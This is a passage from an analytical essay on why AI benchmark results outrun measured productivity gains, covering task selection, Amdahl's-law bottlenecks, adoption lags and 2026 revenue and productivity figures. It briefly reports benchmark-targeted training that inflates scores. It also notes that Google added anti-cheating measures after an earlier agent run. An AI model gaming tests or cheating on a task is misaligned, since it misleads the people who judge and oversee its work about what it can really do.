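One could object that the argument implies AI should be of little use in most paid work, since hardly any of it has all four properties. Yet AI helps lawyers write persuasive letters and professionals develop new products. AI has also settled famous problems that nobody knew were solvable, and 25 features of METR's tasks hardly predicted where newer models fail.

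The best reply is that the importance of a missing property depends on how much human time it takes to make up for it. No program can grade a persuasive letter, but a lawyer can read a draft in two minutes. Similarly, a proof checker makes up for the missing guarantee on an open problem. At the cookware shop, however, nobody can find out in two minutes whether customers will accept a €7 shipping fee. The argument is therefore sound for work where goals, facts or checks take a lot of human time to supply. Such work makes up a smaller part of the economy than all the work that lacks at least one property.

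Benchmark scores don't overstate AI's usefulness to every employer. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models the gap between performance on a benchmark and at work as a difference between the benchmark's mix of tasks and the organisation's. In this model, AI does worse at work than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation's most common tasks are the ones AI handles worst.

Suppose an agent fails at 10% of coding tasks and 60% of tasks that involve finding out what a client wants. On a benchmark with 90% coding tasks and 10% client tasks, it fails 15% of the time. If the shop developer's work is 40% coding tasks and 60% client tasks, the agent fails at 40% of the developer's tasks overall. For a contractor who receives only complete specifications, it fails 10% of the time, so the benchmark overstates the agent's failure rate on that contractor's work. Gans recommends that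 AI companies report scores by type of task, so that each organisation can apply its own weights.

### Tests that nobody meant as economic forecasts

Epoch AI has suggested that benchmarks predict economic effects badly because their makers never designed them to. In 2016, language model researchers hardly considered that their models might do paid work. They wanted cheap, simple tests and didn't expect AI to improve so fast that people would read the scores as forecasts about jobs.

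This explanation of how tasks came to be selected supports the argument, but it applies less to newer tests. Epoch AI now builds benchmarks partly to answer questions about economic impact, and OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from the industries that contribute most to GDP.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that AI's economic impact seemed "dramatically behind" its test results. His explanation was that AI companies want good scores when they release a model, so they take inspiration from the tests when choosing tasks for reinforcement learning, perhaps without meaning to. If models are also poor at applying what they learn to other tasks, this training improves their test scores but little else.

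Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models resemble the first. As an example of the result, he described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains.

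If Sutskever is right that training aimed at the tests is the main problem, models should do badly on a new kind of puzzle that no company has trained for, even if it has a clear goal, complete information and an answer key. If task selection is the main problem, they should do well on that puzzle, and their scores should fall only when the goal, some of the information or the answer key is missing.

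Neither account fully fits the evidence so far. Models did badly on one tidy test, Epoch AI's furniture puzzle, but that may be because of its pictures. No training set could have contained proofs of the conjectures that AI settled in 2026, which counts against the idea that models can only repeat what they were trained on, although they had probably been trained on many other proofs. A milder version of Sutskever's account, in which skills carry over well within mathematics and less well beyond it, fits an experiment by Yin and colleagues. Training a small model on mathematics improved its conversation much less than training it on conversation did.

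Patel suggested that companies could train on a wider range of tasks, including ones that reward good judgement. If that is the only remedy, AI will get better at each kind of work only when somebody builds training tasks for it. AI would then improve first at work that is easy to check, for the reasons in Wei's "verifier's law", so Sutskever's account would predict much the same pattern as task selection.

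### Slow adoption, cost and missing skills

The best-known rival explanation is that organisations take a long time to adopt any new technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates progress in methods, which benchmarks measure, from progress in applications. But Narayanan and Kapoor also accept much of the task-selection argument. They argue that the bar exam, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10%, puts too much weight on knowledge of the law and too little on practical skills that are hard to test.

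Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that even a system with those practical skills would take time to affect the economy. They list several "speed limits": companies have to build products, change how their staff work and deal with regulation. Even if an agent could handle the cookware shop's refunds perfectly, the shop would still have to connect it to the payment system and decide who is responsible for a wrong refund. The owner might also want to watch it for a few months first.

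In 1990, the economist Paul David described a long delay of this kind in the adoption of electricity. Many factory owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts, so they gained little. The big gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that AI use was growing rapidly among both consumers and firms, but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. Most of the analysis dates from June.

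It is harder to say why firms don't use it more. Epoch AI cites a 2025 survey in which 27% of respondents had never deliberately used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools weren't helpful, required or used in their jobs, while 14% said they didn't understand how to use them and 12% said they didn't trust them. The most common answer covers both explanations, since a tool can be unhelpful because it can't do the work or unused because the employer hasn't bought it.

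*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that benchmarks can miss practical usefulness and that adoption can be slow, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. The objection seems fair regarding the eventual size of that impact, which could be large even if adoption takes ten years. AI may also shorten the delay by helping with its own adoption. An agent can write the program that connects it to the shop's payment system, whereas a factory's motors couldn't help rearrange the floor.

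The price of computing is probably a temporary obstacle. Barak, on Windows on Theory, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of ten or more each year. If an agent uses €20 of computing to handle a refund today, the same work would cost about €2 in a year and 20 cents in two. If the trend continues, high prices can delay a particular use by a year or two, but not much longer.

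The cost of the human time spent preparing and checking AI's work doesn't fall at that rate. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google hadn't reported how many attempts it took. Google had also added measures against cheating after an earlier run. The $916.92 leaves out the work of turning a vague ambition into a precise description, which may have been the most expensive part of the project.

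Weak perception is a separate problem, though it probably explained more in 2025 than it does now, since agents have become much better at using a computer. Their inability to do physical work matters more. Epoch AI estimates that people can do roughly 35% of US tasks remotely, so even a perfect agent would leave most tasks to people or robots.

### A ceiling on the total gain

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the gain. Suppose a share s of the working time goes to tasks that AI makes k times faster. The whole job then takes (1 − s) + s/k times as long as before, so the total speed-up is 1/((1 − s) + s/k). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

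Say the shop's developer has a ten-hour job, with six hours of programming and four hours of reading complaints, calling the warehouse and asking the owner what to do, so s is 0.6. If AI makes the programming 10 times faster, the programming takes 36 minutes and the whole job takes 4.6 hours, which makes the developer about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time, the job would still take four hours, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.5 times.

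| Share of the work AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

Barak applies the same formula to the whole economy, following a model by the economist Benjamin Jones. In a Windows on Theory post, he puts the software industry at about 2% of GDP, so automating it completely would raise GDP by at most about 2%. More realistically, if all software work became 46% more productive, as programmers did at the company He and colleagues studied, GDP would rise by about 0.6% under the formula. AI could therefore greatly change software, the field where it is most useful, with little effect on GDP.

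The bottleneck formula is compatible with task selection as an explanation. It works even if AI never fails at anything it tries, but it doesn't explain why AI leaves some of the work alone. In the developer's job, the four slow hours are the ones with an unclear goal and missing information. A benchmark made of the programming alone would show a tenfold gain, and the four hours it left out would look like a human bottleneck.

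In that case, better programming scores will help the shop only a little. If AI sped up programming by a factor of 100 instead of 10, the job would take about 4.1 hours instead of 4.6. An AI system that halved the time spent finding out what the owner wants would cut it to 2.6 hours.

Other bottlenecks don't depend on what AI can do. The owner may insist on approving every price because the money is theirs, and a law may require a human signature. People can also remove some of these limits at their own risk, as developers at He and colleagues' company did when they let more code through without a second person reviewing it.

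The formula assumes, optimistically, that the slow part stays the same size. If the developer needs an extra hour to check the AI's code, the job takes 5.6 hours and the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.8. The time saved must also go to something useful. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* warned that some estimates take this for granted. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that gains on single tasks don't automatically become gains for a firm, and that much depends on what else the firm invests in.

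But the share of work that AI speeds up can grow. Barak considers a case where the part that AI can't do halves every six months, an assumption he calls extremely aggressive. In two years, AI would go from doing half the tasks in an industry to doing about 97%, and the upper limit on the overall speed-up would rise from 2 times to 32 times. Automation has historically spread much more slowly. Still, the example shows how the speed-up can stay small for years and then grow quickly, without any change in the pace of technical progress.

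### Revenue, use and productivity in late 2026

AI companies' sales no longer look weak. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026) and about 12 times as much as a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*, 2026). By the end of October, its run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

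That is a lot for one company, but $81 billion would be only about 0.24% of US GDP, which is about $34 trillion, even if every customer were American. Another year of twelvefold growth would bring the figure to nearly 3%, though companies rarely grow that fast for long. Revenue is also only indirect evidence that AI is useful. Customers presumably expect to gain more than they pay, but some are still experimenting.

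GDP itself is a poor guide, because building data centres raises GDP even if nobody's work gets faster. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate that the building boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Extra spending on data centres had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count as American output. Including the effect of higher share prices brought the estimate to about 0.6%.

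Other estimates are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) relays a report that AI-related developments could account for about a third of growth. The economy has grown by around 2.5% a year, according to a San Francisco Fed report described in *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026). That makes roughly 5.5% since the building boom began in mid-2024. Furman's 0.6% is about a ninth of that. Such shares depend heavily on whether the estimate subtracts imports, and neither measures whether AI has made anyone more productive.

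Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, comes closer to measuring that. It rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing (Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026)). Growth over the previous three quarters must therefore have averaged only about 1.6% a year, and one stronger quarter isn't enough to show a new trend.

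Productivity growth looks better in the last few years than in the 2010s. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an average of 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% since 2022. But it argues that the pattern across industries doesn't clearly point to technology. Carollo and colleagues also think the improvement mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. Growth over the past year, when AI improved fastest, was 2.1%, slightly below the recent average.

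The clearest sign of an effect on productivity comes from the information sector, where one would expect it. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI appeared, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity more widely too, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

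Official figures may be missing some of the gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have argued that a new general-purpose technology (one with uses throughout the economy) can make productivity look worse at first. Syverson (2026) considers AI plausibly the newest such technology. Suppose the shop's staff spend a tenth of their hours writing down what they know so that agents can use it. Statisticians count those hours as work but don't count the notes as output, so measured productivity falls by about 10% even though the notes are valuable. Later, when the notes start to raise output, productivity looks better than it really is.

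AI could also be contributing to growth even if the growth rate is ordinary. As Barak notes, US GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the computer changed that rate for long. Without them, growth might well have slowed.

"Weak" therefore no longer describes AI's effect on programming, where output has clearly risen, or what customers will pay for AI. The effect on productivity across the whole US economy was still weak, at least up to September 2026.

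### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that a different change would make AI more useful at work:

| Explanation | What one would see if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Task selection | The same model helps far more once staff receive clear goals, the relevant facts and a reliable check |
| Slow adoption | Firms keep gaining for years from a model that hasn't changed |
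| Human bottlenecks | Output rises when a firm adds reviewers or drops approvals, but hardly at all with a better model |
| Cost | Use jumps when the price falls and ability stays the same |
| Training aimed at the tests | Scores drop on new, tidy tests of a kind that nobody trained for |
| Weak perception | AI does much better when the same work arrives as text instead of screens and pictures |
| Lags in statistics | Later revisions and company accounts show gains that the first figures missed |

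Existing studies rarely isolate one of these factors. At the company studied by He and colleagues, developers gained more from AI the longer they used it, which is consistent with slow adoption, but the models also improved during those months. The gap that Demirer and colleagues found between pull requests and releases is consistent with a human bottleneck. Task selection could also explain it, because deciding what to release is harder to specify and check than writing code.

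No single percentage can describe how much of the gap between AI's scores and its economic effect is due to task selection, because the causes of the gap depend on one another. Suppose an agent could save the shop's developer six hours a week, but only if the owner both writes clear requests and stops approving every change by hand. Either improvement alone saves one hour. If the owner starts with clear requests, they save one hour, and dropping the approvals then saves another five. If the owner drops the approvals first, the clear requests save five. Vague requests therefore explain either 17% or 83% of the missing six hours, depending only on which improvement comes first.

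Calculating what percentage the choice of tasks explains also requires a total, and nobody knows how much growth a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest problems should have produced. Economists who forecast growth directly, without using the scores, don't agree either. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that reach very different results from the same formula. The formula essentially multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. With invented inputs, a 5% share and a 15% saving give a gain of 0.75%, while 25% and 30%, which seem just as reasonable at first sight, give 7.5%.

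Barak puts Acemoglu's forecast at about 0.1% of extra growth a year and Goldman Sachs's at about 1.5%. Someone who expected 0.1% has no reason to be disappointed by the 2026 productivity figures, and so has no gap to explain.

A single company could still measure the causes for its own work. It could randomly divide similar teams into four groups and give them all the same model. One group would get an analyst who writes complete briefs and tests, another would be free to use the AI's work without the usual approvals, a third would get both changes, and the fourth would get neither. Comparing the groups would show how much each change helps alone and how much more they help together. To avoid the omission in Google's $916.92 figure, the company would have to count the analyst's hours as part of the cost.
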